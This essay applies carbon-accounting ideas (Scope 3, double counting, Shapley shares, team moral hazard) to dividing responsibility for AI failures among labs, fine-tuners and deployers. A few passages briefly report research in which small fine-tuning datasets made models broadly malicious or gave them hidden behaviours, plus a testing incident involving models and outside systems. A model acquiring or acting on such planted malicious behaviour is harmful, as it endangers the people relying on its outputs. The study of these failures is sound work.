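A tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet by the same amount whether it comes from a steelworks or a car, and accountants can convert other greenhouse gases into the same unit. AI failures have no common unit, so a company's total would mean very little. Nobody knows, for example, how many lost job interviews equal one chatbot answer that tells a customer to mix two dangerous cleaning products.

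Even a single failure may not divide into separate contributions from each party. The rejected mother lost 2 places to the original model and 7 to fine-tuning, which put her 21st. With only the first loss she would have come 14th, and with only the second 19th, both within the cut-off of 20. The rejection therefore needed both biases, and it would not have happened with a cut-off at 25. The software company may have caused seven-ninths of the fall in rank, but that fraction doesn't measure its share in causing the rejection. The mixed datasets in Clarke and colleagues' experiments interacted even more strongly, since neither produced the hidden behaviour alone.

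According to an article from London Business School, investigators can trace pollution's causal chain from a factory to a river to a town, whereas harms from technology tend to emerge from interactions. This contrast oversimplifies pollution. Gillenwater argues that no unit of greenhouse gas ever had a single cause, because customers, suppliers and many others contributed to its release.

Each unit of emissions comes from a single physical source, such as a chimney or an exhaust pipe, so accountants can record it without settling what caused it. A regulator could choose an equivalent point for AI by convention, for example by counting each failure where it takes effect. In recruitment, that would always be at the employer, so the retailer would have to record the whole 9-place bias as its own, even though it could not retrain the model.

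The harm a model does also depends on how it is used. A model that favours unbroken careers may do no harm when it drafts advertisements, but people may miss out on interviews when another company uses it to rank applicants. With agents, the context may change without any company deciding to change it. Schnurr describes a general-purpose assistant with tools and access to an organisation's systems that starts contributing to a high-risk task nobody deployed it for. He observes that the AI Act's rule on changes of purpose fits such a system badly, because the rule is written for cases where somebody chose the new purpose. An account based on what each company sold or bought would also fail to cover a change that nobody chose.

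### The hospital that updated one system

Schnurr's hospital case shows how a failure can arise between two products that each pass their own tests. The hospital connects four systems from four vendors. System A scores patients' surgical risk. System C, the ward alarm, uses those scores to set its limits, which are tight for high-risk patients and looser for everyone else so that constant alarms don't wear out the nurses. System B also uses A's scores to suggest anaesthetic doses, and System D uses C's output to help staff allocate beds and decide on discharges.

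Suppose, with invented numbers, that a planned update makes A more accurate for elderly patients and lowers an 80-year-old woman's risk score from 65 to 50. C treats patients who score 60 or above as high-risk. It alerts a nurse when a high-risk patient's heart rate reaches 110, or when any other patient's reaches 130. C's vendor tested these limits with A's old scores. After her operation, the woman's heart rate reaches 120. C would have alerted a nurse before the update, but now it does not. C also sends D a reassuring figure, so D may suggest moving her out of intensive care.

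The missed alarm is difficult to sort into scopes. It falls in Scope 1 for C's vendor, which changed nothing and may not know about the update. For A's vendor, whose product has improved, it falls in Scope 3. The link between the two vendors has no obvious place in either account, because carbon accounting's categories mostly follow purchases and sales, and the vendors may never have bought anything from each other. The alarm fits best in the hospital's Scope 1, since the hospital connected the systems, but the hospital would have had to know that a better risk score could make the alarm worse.

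A power station may also emit more because its coal has changed, but a meter on the chimney will show the increase. A missed alarm goes unrecorded unless someone looks for patients who deteriorated without an alarm. Schnurr leaves open how to divide responsibility here. At the least, the hospital would need to be told of each vendor's update and to rerun its tests on the connected systems afterwards.

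### Does influence make a company responsible?

Gillenwater thinks Scope 3 is badly designed even for carbon. *What is Greenhouse Gas Accounting?* (Gillenwater, 2023) argues that a company's "ability to influence" emissions cannot set the boundary of its inventory, because its decisions indirectly influence an almost unlimited range of emissions.

A follow-up in the GHG Management Institute's *What is GHG Accounting?* uses the example of ten people who break a window by throwing rocks together, after ten others knowingly collected the rocks. If responsibility means blame, all twenty are responsible. Gillenwater sees Scope 3 as working this way, and thinks each added company dilutes accountability. Limiting responsibility to sole causes doesn't help, because no company is the sole cause of an indirect emission, so every company's indirect total would be zero. He calls it "ludicrous" to pick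 the most influential company, or to divide each tonne by percentages of causation, unless someone wants to create a new field of accounting for causes.

He prefers the way a project manager assigns tasks, where colleagues help one another but each task has one owner who answers for it. For emissions, he would require a physical connection between a company and a source, and allocate each emission to one company within a defined group, in proportion to the matter or energy that flows between them. Companies would use a separate statement to report what they had achieved by influencing others.

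The proportional rule would work badly for AI. Data is the closest equivalent to a physical flow, and a fine-tuner that adds 3 million tokens to a model trained on 18 trillion has supplied about one six-millionth of the data. Yet Betley and colleagues made a model broadly malicious with only 6,000 examples. Assigning each task to a single owner transfers to AI much better. Someone at the software company can own the test for employment gaps, and someone at the retailer can own the check on rejected applications, without anyone first measuring who caused what.

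A good reply is that Scope 3 helps a company find where it could use its influence. The *Scope 3* article, though mostly critical, gives the example of Trane Technologies, which makes heating and cooling equipment. Most of Trane's carbon footprint comes from the power its products use and the refrigerants they leak. Trane can reduce both through redesign, and it has set a reduction target on that basis. If it had looked only at its own factories, it would have missed most of what it could change.

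Gillenwater agrees that a Scope 3 investigation is useful for finding "hot spots" in a value chain, but he objects to entering the results as the company's own emissions. The rules may be changing partly in line with his view. The GHG Management Institute's *What is GHG Accounting?* (2025) proposes four separate statements, including a physical inventory with a much narrower Scope 3. A working group of the GHG Protocol (2026) has also proposed reporting in several statements, and NewClimate Institute's *Strengthening scope 3 and product carbon footprint rules* (2026) reports that the Protocol is revising its Scope 3 guidance.

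For AI, this suggests keeping one list of tasks, each with an owner, and another of ways a company could use its influence. The retailer's second list might include asking its supplier for test results broken down by length of employment gap, or buying a different tool. Failing to do everything on that list would not by itself make the retailer answerable for the lab's training.

EU data protection law already uses influence to define responsibility, within limits. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, describe how the EU's Court of Justice decides who is a "controller", the party mainly answerable for how personal data are processed. A company can be a controller because it influenced the processing, even without access to the data, but it does not normally answer for stages it did not actually influence. The court looks at the facts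 rather than at what the contract calls each party. Its test largely avoids Gillenwater's objection, which is to *potential* influence. Under that test, the software company would answer for the recruiters' verdicts it chose to train on, but not for every use a customer makes of the ranking.

### How little of the chain each company can see

To account for the whole chain, companies need to know who else is in it. A company generally knows the firms it deals with directly, and perhaps the firms they deal with, but often none beyond that. Cobbe and colleagues call this limit the company's "accountability horizon". Carbon accountants have a similar problem. According to an estimate in the *Scope 3* article, direct suppliers account for only a third of a company's supply-chain emissions on average.

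AI supply chains are harder to map than most because they can change from one use to the next. Cobbe and colleagues describe a video service that, when it detects a face, sends the image to a second company's recognition service, which may then trigger a third company's alert. If no face appears, the other two companies play no part. The full chain may be visible only after it has produced a result. One large cloud company may also appear in the chain several times. If it hosts the application, supplies an AI service and rents servers to another supplier, it would have entries in several scopes for the same failure.

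A supplier may use its customers' data to improve the model, which blurs the difference between upstream and downstream. A big supplier also barely depends on any one customer, so it can offer standard terms that disclaim responsibility while reserving the right to change or withdraw the service.

Cobbe and colleagues conclude that often no company knows enough about both how a system is made and how it is used to assess its risks reliably, and that risk management is therefore arguably the wrong basis for regulation. That conclusion is too strong for the recruitment example, because the retailer can test the finished tool on pairs of applications that are identical except for the gap, without knowing how the lab trained the model. The test won't identify where the bias began, but it will show that the tool is unfit to use. The horizon is a much bigger obstacle to filling in Scopes 2 and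 3 than to checking what a company itself deploys.

Other proposals rely less on a company's position in the chain. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (2023) assigns responsibility by principles that include transparency, incentives and efficacy. Reed and colleagues would consider each company's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm. These tests can point to different companies. In the recruitment example, the software company contributed most of the bias, the retailer controlled the cut-off, and the lab may have been the only one that knew about the original 2 places.

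Someone still has to identify the companies in the supply chain. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) reports that researchers have documented relatively little about the relationships between organisations in these chains. If the retailer filled in its column of the table today, it could describe its own settings and perhaps test the tool it bought, but it might not be able to name the lab.

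## Is it a mistake to count one failure against several companies?

Counting one failure against several companies is a mistake if someone then adds the counts together or pays compensation on each of them, but it does no harm if each company uses its own count to decide what to fix. Giving companies enough reason to prevent harm may require charging them, in total, for more than 100 per cent of it.

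### When the overlap spoils a total

Scope 3 deliberately counts the same emissions for more than one company. GHG Protocol's *Scope 3 Frequently Asked Questions* gives the example of an electrical appliance. The power station's emissions count in its Scope 1, in the appliance user's Scope 2, and in the Scope 3 of both the manufacturer and the shop. The manufacturer can make the appliance more efficient, the shop can stock better models and the user can run it less. If only the power station counted the emissions, the other three would have no figure to check whether these steps were reducing emissions.

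Condon notes that some people call the overlap "a feature, not a bug". Condon describes an oil well whose emissions appear in the accounts of the oil company, its bank, its insurer, its shareholders and a carmaker. The insurer's entry may be the most useful to someone who wants less drilling, because far fewer companies insure oil wells than buy oil.

But an investor with shares in the oil company, the bank and the insurer would count the well's emissions three times. Ducoulombier (2024), in *Scope for Divergence*, warns that such portfolio totals can mislead. Companies also become harder to compare, because emissions are counted fewer times when one company owns more of the value chain. In the earlier car example, three companies reported a total of 72 tonnes for 34 tonnes of actual emissions. If the carmaker bought the steelmaker, the reported total would fall to 68 tonnes, while actual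 emissions would stay the same.

Leaving out Scope 3 can mislead even more. Ducoulombier found that Apple's Scope 1 and 2 emissions per dollar of revenue were about 200 times lower than Samsung's, because Apple had outsourced its manufacturing. Including Scope 3 shrank the gap to a low two-digit percentage.

The GHG Protocol is stricter when money is involved. Several companies may say they worked together on a reduction, but if it earns a credit, they should agree by contract which of them owns the reduction.

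AI incident statistics could go wrong in the same way. Suppose the lab, the recruitment-software company and the retailer all report the same biased shortlist. A regulator that added up reports would conclude that outsourced ranking tools fail three times as often as tools that one company builds and uses itself. Giving each failure a reference number would solve this, since the regulator could count the failure once and still see every company involved.

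Total compensation also has to equal the loss. The rejected applicant lost one interview, so she should receive the value of one interview in total, even if joint and several liability lets her claim the full amount from any one of the companies.

### Two companies and a loss of 100

Accountants who divide emissions among companies usually want the shares to add up to 100 per cent. Caro, Corbett and colleagues (2013), in *Double counting in supply chain carbon footprinting*, asked whether such shares lead companies to put the right amount of effort into cutting emissions. Their model breaks a supply chain's footprint into processes, and any combination of firms can influence each process. In one scenario, a government divides the emissions among the firms and taxes each on its share. In the other, a leading firm offsets the whole chain's emissions and recovers some of the cost from the other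 firms by contract.

In both scenarios, firms made the best effort only if their portions added up to more than the actual emissions, even when the tax equalled the full cost of the emissions to society. *Carbon-Optimal and Carbon-Neutral Supply Chains*, an earlier version of the paper, calls the usual concern with avoiding double counting "misguided" as a basis for incentives.

An invented example with a model provider and a deployer shows why. Each can take care or not, and care costs 25. The expected loss is the average harm to other people.

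| Who takes care | Expected loss | Cost of care | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| One company | 60 | 25 | 85 |
| Both | 20 | 50 | 70 |

Suppose a provider and a deployer face a loss of 100, and each can spend 25 on care to reduce it by 40. It is best if both do. But if the law makes each company pay half of whatever loss occurs, a provider that takes care spends 25 and saves only 20, because the deployer saves the other 20. The deployer faces the same incentive, so neither takes care and the loss stays at 100.

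Taking care is worth the cost to a company only if its share of the loss, *s*, satisfies *s* × 40 ≥ 25, so *s* must be at least 62.5 per cent. For both companies to take care, their shares must total at least 125 per cent. A split of 70 and 30 would lead one company to take care and reduce the total cost to 85, but no split that adds up to 100 per cent would lead both to do so.

At exactly 62.5 per cent, a company would be indifferent between taking care and not, so suppose the law makes each company pay 65 per cent of the loss. Both companies then take care, the expected loss falls to 20, and together they pay 26. The victims have lost only 20, so the other 6 should go to the state, as a fine or a tax.

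The extra charge has drawbacks. The two companies spend 76, including the cost of care, while a single company that both trained and deployed the model would spend 70 for the same result. This gives them some reason to merge and a stronger reason to settle complaints quietly before a regulator hears of them.

The extra isn't always necessary either. If care cost 15 instead of 25, a half share would be enough, because each company would save 20 by spending 15. More generally, equal shares among *n* companies work if each company's care prevents losses of at least *n* times its cost. Testing a ranking tool on a few thousand pairs of applications probably meets this condition, but retraining a large model to fix a rare fault may not.

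### The team problem behind it

The result goes back to *Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmstrom, 1982), which studied people who produce something together and share the proceeds. Nobody can observe how hard each member works, only what the team produces. Border's lecture notes on the paper, *Moral hazard in teams* (2004), set out the proof.

The argument is easy to restate for harm. Let *aᵢ* be the money company *i* spends on care and *L* the expected loss. The total of losses and care is lowest when the last euro each company spends prevents exactly one euro of loss:

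−∂*L*/∂*aᵢ* = 1

A company that bears only a share *sᵢ* of the loss stops spending when

−*sᵢ* × ∂*L*/∂*aᵢ* = 1

Both equations can hold only if *sᵢ* = 1, so every company has to bear the whole loss. Their shares then add up to 200 per cent for two companies and 300 per cent for three. The provider and deployer needed only 125 per cent because their care was all-or-nothing and prevented much more loss than it cost. When companies can adjust their spending freely, the last euro worth spending always prevents barely more than a euro of loss, so a company that bears less than the full loss won't spend it.

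Border calls this short version a "fake proof", because it covers only sharing rules that change smoothly with output. His full proof covers any rule. Since nobody can tell which member slacked, a fall in output must cut every member's pay by enough to deter that member from slacking. With *n* members, total pay would have to fall by about *n* times as much as output. But if the team always shares out exactly what it produces, total pay falls only as much as output does.

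Holmstrom's remedy is for an outsider to run a scheme in which the members' payments don't always add up to the team's output. In Border's version, each member gets a fixed bonus if output reaches the target and nothing if it falls short, even though there is still some output to share. A regulator can be the outsider for AI companies. Fines under the AI Act already allow this, since each is for a company's own breach and the total doesn't have to equal the harm.

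Later work limits both the remedy and the original result. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, showed that Holmstrom's scheme does not generally work if team members dislike risk. That is a serious problem for a small software company, because one large penalty could bankrupt it even if the failure was partly bad luck.

*Joint Production in Teams* shows that shares adding up to 100 per cent can lead to the best effort after all if there are enough separate things to measure. In nearly all cases, the condition is

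(total kinds of effort) ÷ (*n* − 1) < (number of measures)

If the lab, the software company and the retailer each have one kind of care to take, the left side is 3 ÷ 2 = 1.5, so two measures are enough. If each has three kinds, it is 9 ÷ 2 = 4.5, so they need five. A regulator that knows only how many parents missed out on interviews has one measure, and test results for the fine-tuned model would give it a second. Comparing versions of a model at each stage of the chain can therefore make exact shares work better, as well as helping to investigate a single failure.

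### What a court would have to know

A negligence rule avoids the team problem because each company pays only if it took less care than it owed.

Suppose a court knows that the provider and the deployer each had a duty to take the precaution that costs 25. If the deployer took care and the provider did not, the provider alone is negligent and faces the whole expected loss of 60. If neither took care, they share the loss of 100 and the provider pays 50. Either way, spending 25 is cheaper. The same is true for the deployer, so both take care and neither is charged for more than the actual loss.

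| Rule | Who takes care | Expected loss | Companies pay for harm | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent each | Neither | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 70 and 30 per cent | One company | 60 | 60 | 85 |
| 65 per cent each | Both | 20 | 26 | 70 |
| Negligence, well-informed court | Both | 20 | 0 | 70 |

(The last column counts harm and care. It leaves out payments between the companies, the victims and the state, since these only move money around.)

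Under the negligence rule, the victims bear the remaining loss of 20, because both companies met their duties. The rule also depends on the court knowing which precautions were worth taking and whether each company took them. That seems manageable for employment gaps, because a test on paired applications is an obvious precaution that costs little, and the court can check whether the software company has a record of one.

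Emergent misalignment is a much harder case, because so few people foresaw it before 2025 that a court could hardly have held that a fine-tuner had a duty to test for it. Courts can also set the standard too low. If the court in the example accepted a check that costs 5 and reduces the expected loss by 5, each company would do only that check, and the expected loss would be 90.

A regulator can charge both the provider and the deployer the full loss without knowing what precautions cost or how much loss they prevent. Each company would compare the cost of its own precautions with their entire benefit, and so make the right choice about whether to take them. But together they would pay 40 for an expected loss of 20, which is hard to defend as fair when both have been careful.

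### Exact shares along a chain

People dividing a single bill still need shares that add up to 100 per cent. Gallego and Lenzen (2005), in *A consistent input-output formulation of shared producer and consumer responsibility*, devised a way to divide an environmental impact among everyone in a supply chain. The shares add up to the whole impact without overlapping, and they get smaller the further someone is along the chain from where the impact happens.

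*Shared producer and consumer responsibility* (Lenzen, Murray and colleagues, 2007) explains the method with food in a glass jar. It measures each company's impact as an ecological footprint, in hectares of land. If everyone counts all the land used at their own stage and every earlier one, the footprints add up to almost five times the real total. They add up to the real total if each supplier instead keeps half of what reaches it and passes on the rest.

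| | Own footprint | Everything counted | Half passed on | Shared by value added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sand mine | 8.0 | 8.0 | 4.0 | 4.00 |
| Glass maker | 0.4 | 8.4 | 2.2 | 2.20 |
| Jar maker | 0.2 | 8.6 | 1.2 | 1.44 |
| Food manufacturer | 0.2 | 8.8 | 0.7 | 0.74 |
| Consumer | 0.0 | 8.8 | 0.7 | 0.42 |
| Total, hectares | 8.8 | 42.6 | 8.8 | 8.8 |

A weakness of fixed halves is that companies could lower other people's shares just by splitting themselves up on paper. If the food manufacturer sells through an agent who only passes the jars on, the agent takes 0.35 hectares and the consumer's share drops from 0.7 to 0.35.

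Lenzen and colleagues' solution is to base the portion each company keeps on its value added, the part of its sales revenue that it created itself. The glass maker buys sand for $1.6 million and sells glass for $3.2 million, so it keeps half of the footprint that reaches it. The jar maker adds 60 per cent of its product's value, so it keeps 60 per cent. A company that adds no value keeps nothing, and nobody else's share changes. They argue that a company that adds a lot of value usually transforms its product a lot and so has more control over it.

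Scaling down double-counted figures until they add up does not solve the agent problem. Lenzen and colleagues discuss an earlier proposal of this kind, for three companies in a supply chain that emit 50, 30 and 20 units. Counting each company's own emissions plus everything upstream gives 50, 80 and 100, which the proposal scales down to shares of 22, 35 and 43 per cent. If an agent who emits nothing is added at the end of the chain, the shares become 15, 24, 30 and 30 per cent. The agent gets the same share as the last company, and all three companies' shares fall.

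For AI, the harm usually happens at the deployer's end of the chain, so responsibility would have to be shared back towards the lab. If each company kept half of the responsibility that reached it and passed the rest back, the retailer would have 50 per cent of the responsibility for a bad ranking, and the software company and the lab would have 25 per cent each. With a reseller between the retailer and the software company, the software company's and the lab's shares would fall to 12.5 per cent each.

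Dividing responsibility by value added would handle the case of the reseller, but value added is a poor measure of control over a model. A lab that publishes its weights for free may earn nothing from them, even though its training shapes everything customers build on them.

Even a neat division of responsibility by value can give companies bad incentives. *Allocating Emissions Among Co-Products* considers a supplier whose emissions are divided among its products according to their value. A tax on the emissions assigned to the main product can then increase emissions, because it gives the supplier a reason to cut that product's price and sell more of it.

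### The Shapley value

The Shapley value, from game theory, is another way to divide the harm exactly, and it doesn't use prices. Each company's share is the amount it adds to the harm when it joins, averaged over every order in which the companies could join one at a time. *A unified cooperative model for environmental costs in supply chains* (Ciardiello, Genovese and Simpson, 2018) applies this method to pollution along a linear supply chain.

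In this example, a base model produces harmful outputs 1 per cent of the time when used alone. The rate is 20 per cent with only fine-tuning added, 4 per cent with only the deployer's set-up added, and 40 per cent with both. Without the base model there are no outputs, so the rate is zero. The model provider, fine-tuner and deployer can join in six orders, and each row shows how many percentage points each company adds to the rate in one of those orders.

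| Order of joining | Provider | Fine-tuner | Deployer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider, fine-tuner, deployer | 1 | 19 | 20 |
| Provider, deployer, fine-tuner | 1 | 36 | 3 |
| Fine-tuner, provider, deployer | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Fine-tuner, deployer, provider | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Deployer, provider, fine-tuner | 4 | 36 | 0 |
| Deployer, fine-tuner, provider | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 17.7 | 15.2 | 7.2 |
| Share of the 40 points | 44% | 38% | 18% |

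The provider has the largest share, although its model is nearly harmless by itself. Most of that share comes from the two orders in which the provider joins last, where it is credited with all 40 points because there was no model before it joined. If the provider improved its model until it produced no harmful outputs alone, and the other rates stayed the same, its share would fall only from 44.2 to 43.3 per cent.

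The Shapley value therefore measures how necessary a company was, not whether it did anything wrong. For example, if we added a cloud company that only supplied the servers, it would get about 30 per cent, the same as the lab, because nothing runs without servers either. The fine-tuner's share would fall to 26 per cent and the deployer's to 13.

An investigator could bring fault into the calculation by asking what would have happened if each company had done its work properly, instead of what would have happened without that company. Suppose the lab met every standard that applied to it, and careful fine-tuning and a careful set-up would have kept the rate at 1 per cent. The avoidable harm is then 39 percentage points. Applying the same averaging to the other two companies gives the fine-tuner about 71 per cent of that harm, the deployer 29 per cent and the lab nothing. But the investigator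 has to know what careful work would have looked like, as a court does under a negligence rule.

The Shapley value does have a good defence as a way to create incentives. *Incentives and Emission Responsibility Allocation in Supply Chains* models suppliers that know their own costs of cutting emissions and a regulator that doesn't know them. Among all schemes whose shares add up to 100 per cent, the Shapley value keeps pollution closest to the best level in the worst case. It is also transparent and easy to compute.

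This is a reason to choose the Shapley value if the shares have to add up to 100 per cent, but it does not solve Holmstrom's problem. In the example, the provider and the deployer are interchangeable, so the Shapley value gives each of them 50 per cent and neither takes care.

Removing the fine-tuning would reduce the harmful-output rate from 40 to 4 per cent, or by 36 percentage points. Removing the deployer's set-up would reduce it by 20 points, and removing the model would reduce it by all 40. These effects add up to 96 points, or 240 per cent of the actual harm. All three figures are correct because each measures the effect of changing one company's choice while the others stay the same. If the companies' shares must add up to 40 points, at least some companies will be assigned less harm than they could have prevented, and so won't have the full incentive to prevent it.

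### When a second test is worth paying for

Safety duties can overlap in the same way as emissions. Suppose the lab and the software company each run a test that catches 80 per cent of serious faults. If the tests miss faults independently of each other, only 4 per cent get past both. If both companies ask the same model the same questions, they probably miss the same faults, and 20 per cent still get through at twice the expense.

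Two companies' tests combined can also catch fewer faults than one good test. If each company relies on the other and tests less thoroughly, so that each catches only half the faults, 25 per cent get past both even if the tests miss faults independently.

Testing the lab's original model, the fine-tuned version and the finished tool is useful and not duplication, because a test at one stage can't detect the effects of later changes. Independently repeating the lab's own test may also be worthwhile, since the lab has an interest in the result.

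A thousand customers would waste money by repeating that test on the same unchanged model. If each test cost €20,000, they would spend €20 million to learn what the lab or one independent tester could have published.

Mutual reliance is harder to spot, because each company's decision looks reasonable to that company. It played a part in the UK AI Security Institute's July 2026 incident, where the tester in effect relied on the models' safety training to keep them off outside systems, and the labs relied on the tester to manage without the labs' usual filters.

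This can happen if we change the earlier figures so that the expected loss is 100 if nobody takes care, 30 if one company does and 25 if both do, with care still costing each company 25. The second company's care now prevents only 5 in losses, so it is best for just one of them to act. If they share the loss equally, the company that acts pays 40 (25 for care and 15 for harm) and the other pays 15, so each would prefer the other to act. If both wait, each pays 50.

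Charging both companies more doesn't determine which one will act, because neither has a reason to act if it believes the other will. Telling both to take care would work but would waste 20. The cheapest solution is for a regulator or a contract to assign the job to one of them.

### The case for one accountable company

Lenzen and colleagues quote McKerlie, Knight and Thorpe's criticism of "product stewardship", the idea that everyone who designs, makes, sells or uses a product shares responsibility for its environmental effects. The critics found that in practice this approach gave no single party clear responsibility and weakened the push to prevent waste. Michael Gillenwater makes much the same objection to Scope 3, that each added company dilutes accountability.

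The first example gives this view some support. When the provider and the deployer each bear half the loss, neither takes care and the total cost is 100. If the provider bears the whole loss, only the provider takes care, and the total falls to 85. If the provider can pay the deployer 25 to take care, it will, because the deployer's care saves it 40. The total is then 70, the lowest possible, and no one is charged for more than the actual loss.

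Large companies sometimes push others in this way. Condon describes how Walmart arranged for suppliers with approved climate targets to borrow more cheaply based on Walmart's credit. The software firm Salesforce added a clause to its purchasing contracts requiring suppliers to provide "carbon neutral" products or else buy offsets.

But the leading company has to be able to check what it is paying for. In Caro and colleagues' second scenario, one firm took on the entire footprint, and it still needed to over-assign emissions when it recovered the cost from the others. Passing on a percentage of the losses would recreate the team problem inside the contracts. The provider in the example avoids this only by paying for the care itself, so it needs evidence that the deployer tested the tool or assigned somebody to check the rankings.

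A company that answers for every failure also needs enough bargaining power to get information and changes from the other companies involved. A small recruitment-software company could probably get a retailer to send it monthly shortlist figures, but it would have much less chance of getting a large lab to change its training, or even to say what had changed in the latest version of the model.

The argument for making one company responsible is therefore strongest for a single task, such as running the employment-gap test after every update, because a second company doing the same work would add little. It is weaker for a failure that several different precautions could have prevented. In that case, a regulator can assign each precaution to one company and penalise every company that neglected its own, even if the same rejected applicant then counts against all three.

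## What can a company do when its supplier's safety data are missing?

A company whose supplier gives it no safety data can ask for the data, estimate them from what others publish about similar products, or test the product itself. Companies filling in a carbon inventory mostly have only the first two options, because a carmaker can't measure the emissions from steel made last year. A company that buys an AI model can test it, which makes missing data less of an obstacle for common faults but helps much less with rare ones.

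### Four estimates for the same paper

GHG Protocol's *Technical Guidance for Calculating Scope 3 Emissions* (2013) lists four methods for estimating emissions from purchased goods, starting with the one most specific to the supplier. Suppose a retailer buys 50 tonnes of paper for $60,000. The spend-based factor below is the guidance's example for paper mills, and the other figures are invented.

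| Method | What the retailer uses | Estimate, tonnes of CO₂ equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier-specific | The mill's figure for this paper: 0.9 kg per kg | 45 |
| Hybrid | The mill's figure for its own fuel and electricity (25 tonnes), plus averages for pulp, chemicals and transport (27 tonnes) | 52 |
| Average-data | Industry average: 1.2 kg per kg | 60 |
| Spend-based | Average for paper mills: 1,520 tonnes per $1 million | 91 |

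The spend-based estimate is twice the mill's own figure, and it changes with the price paid rather than with the mill's emissions. If the retailer negotiates a 10 per cent discount, the estimate falls to 82 tonnes even though the mill has changed nothing. If the mill installs a cleaner boiler and charges 10 per cent more, the estimate rises to 100 tonnes. The method's advantage is that every company knows what it has spent. The GHG Protocol suggests starting with a rough screening of all purchases, then asking for better data where emissions look largest.

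More specific data can still be less accurate. Suppose a mill emits 10,000 tonnes of greenhouse gases making paper and cardboard, and paper is 40 per cent of its output by weight but 60 per cent by revenue. The mill could attribute either 4,000 or 6,000 tonnes to paper. Partly for this reason, GHG Protocol warns that a supplier's figure may be worse than an industry average. It advises buyers to ask how the supplier calculated the figure, whether anyone has verified it, and how much of it is based on the supplier's own data.

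Using averages also benefits suppliers that don't publish their data. Suppose five mills emit 0.8 kg per kilogram of paper and five others of the same size emit 1.6, so the average is 1.2. If only the cleaner mills publish their figures, buyers who use the average for the others will understate those mills' emissions by a quarter. A default value closer to the worst known result would give the other mills a reason to publish.

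### How large the gaps are

*Harmonizing corporate carbon footprints* (Klaaßen and Stoll, 2021) compared the published emissions of 56 technology companies with what the companies would have reported under consistent rules. It found that the reports left out half of the total, 391 million tonnes a year, split almost evenly between upstream and downstream emissions. For the median company, the corrected total was four times the published one.

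Klaaßen and Stoll corrected three kinds of error. Some companies gave lower figures in their public reports than to CDP, an organisation that collects environmental data through questionnaires. Some counted only part of a category, for instance only certain means of transport in business travel. Others left out whole categories. To correct a partial figure, Klaaßen and Stoll used the median for similar companies, adjusted for size, but they never lowered a figure already above the median. That is defensible, since a partial figure is more likely to be too low than too high, but the method will have assigned too much to some companies that really do emit less than their peers. The 391 million tonnes therefore depend partly on averages too.

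Suppliers often lack the data themselves. Klaaßen and Stoll report that CDP had emissions data from more than 5,500 direct suppliers of 115 companies, but only a third of these suppliers reported any Scope 3 emissions.

Ducoulombier found similar problems across industries. Of more than 23,000 organisations that gave data to CDP in 2023, 37 per cent disclosed emissions in all three scopes. The average company that reported Scope 3 covered just over a third of the 15 categories, and most left out the ones that mattered most. Companies most often disclosed business travel, which is easy to track and usually a tiny source of emissions. One large data provider rejected nearly three-quarters of the corporate reports it had collected because they failed basic plausibility checks. Commercial datasets that fill the gaps with models differ so much that a company's rank can depend on which one an investor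 buys. Opponents of compulsory reporting cite the poor data as a reason against it. Ducoulombier disagrees, and thinks the data are poor because companies have so far mostly reported what suited them.

Even a company with detailed supplier data can arrive at very different emissions totals, depending on how it counts electricity. *Accounting for real decarbonisation of tech supply chains* (Mooldijk and Fraser, 2026) compares two figures that Apple published for its manufacturing emissions in 2025. The total was 32.3 million tonnes using the average emissions of local electricity grids, and 8.1 million after Apple counted the renewable electricity attributed to its suppliers. Just over half of that renewable electricity came from standalone certificates, which Mooldijk and Fraser consider a weak way to get new wind and solar farms built. But the grid-based figure gives Apple no credit for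 long-term contracts that do support new ones. They recommend that companies keep reporting the grid-based figure and add better measures of what they have done.

### Passing the figures along with the product

Suppliers could provide an audited emissions figure with every sale, so that customers don't have to rely on poor estimates. Robert Kaplan and Karthik Ramanna, accounting scholars at Harvard and Oxford, proposed this system, called E-liability, in 2021. Each company adds its own direct emissions to those that came with its purchases, then divides the total among its customers in proportion to what they buy.

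In the earlier car example, the steelmaker would pass 2 tonnes to the carmaker and the power station would pass 1. The carmaker would add 1 tonne from its own gas and pass all 4 to the courier, who would add 30 by burning petrol. Only the courier's account would then hold the 34 tonnes. The carmaker would need to know only how many tonnes its direct suppliers had passed to it, and an auditor could check that figure against invoices.

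The main objection is that the carmaker's account would be empty. NewClimate Institute criticises Carbon Measures, an initiative that ExxonMobil and other companies from high-emitting industries launched in October 2025, because it appears to favour a similar system. If emissions pass to whoever buys the product, they can end with private motorists, who keep no accounts. An oil company or a maker of petrol cars would then have little to report, although its choice of product determines most of the emissions. Carbon Measures has since described its system as an addition to the present rules. NewClimate Institute doubts this, given ExxonMobil's public attacks on those rules, and notes that companies claim to have tested a ledger system although no full method is public.

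The objection is convincing for emissions that occur after a sale. It is weaker for upstream emissions, because a buyer who receives an audited figure of 4 tonnes for a car knows more than one who multiplies the car's price by average emissions per dollar.

AI companies could adopt the useful half of the idea. The lab would hand over a record of its tests and known faults, the recruitment-software company would add its own, and the retailer would get both without first having to find out who the lab was. But responsibility should not pass to the buyer along with the record. If disclosing faults freed the lab from responsibility for them, it could disclose a long list without fixing any of them.

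The GHG Protocol proposes a more modest remedy for carbon in the draft rules of its *Scope 3 Standard Revisions* (2026). Companies would have to show how much of their Scope 3 total comes from each type of data, though they could label some or possibly all of it "unclassified". They would have to cover at least 95 per cent of the emissions that the standard requires, so they would need at least a rough estimate of what they leave out. Companies that have their figures verified would disclose how much of the total was verified. A buyer could no longer base its figure on a share of a supplier's company-wide emissions if the supplier makes very different products, as the mill that makes paper and cardboard might. The GHG Protocol also cautions that the type of data does not by itself show their quality.

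These rules will not be ready soon. In July 2026, GHG Protocol (2026) announced that it would combine its corporate standards with the one from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), consult the public in the second quarter of 2027 and publish the combined standard in the last quarter of 2028. GHG Protocol's *Consolidated Standard Development Plan* (2026) replaces four separate plans, including the one for Scope 2, so the new Scope 2 rules once expected in 2027 will also be delayed.

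### The same ladder for a model

No standard ranks AI safety data in this way, but each method has a rough counterpart.

| Carbon method | Closest counterpart for the recruitment-software company | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier-specific | The lab's test results for the exact version of the model | The lab chooses what to test and what to publish |
| Hybrid | The lab's results, plus the company's own tests of whatever it has changed | Some faults fall between the two sets of tests |
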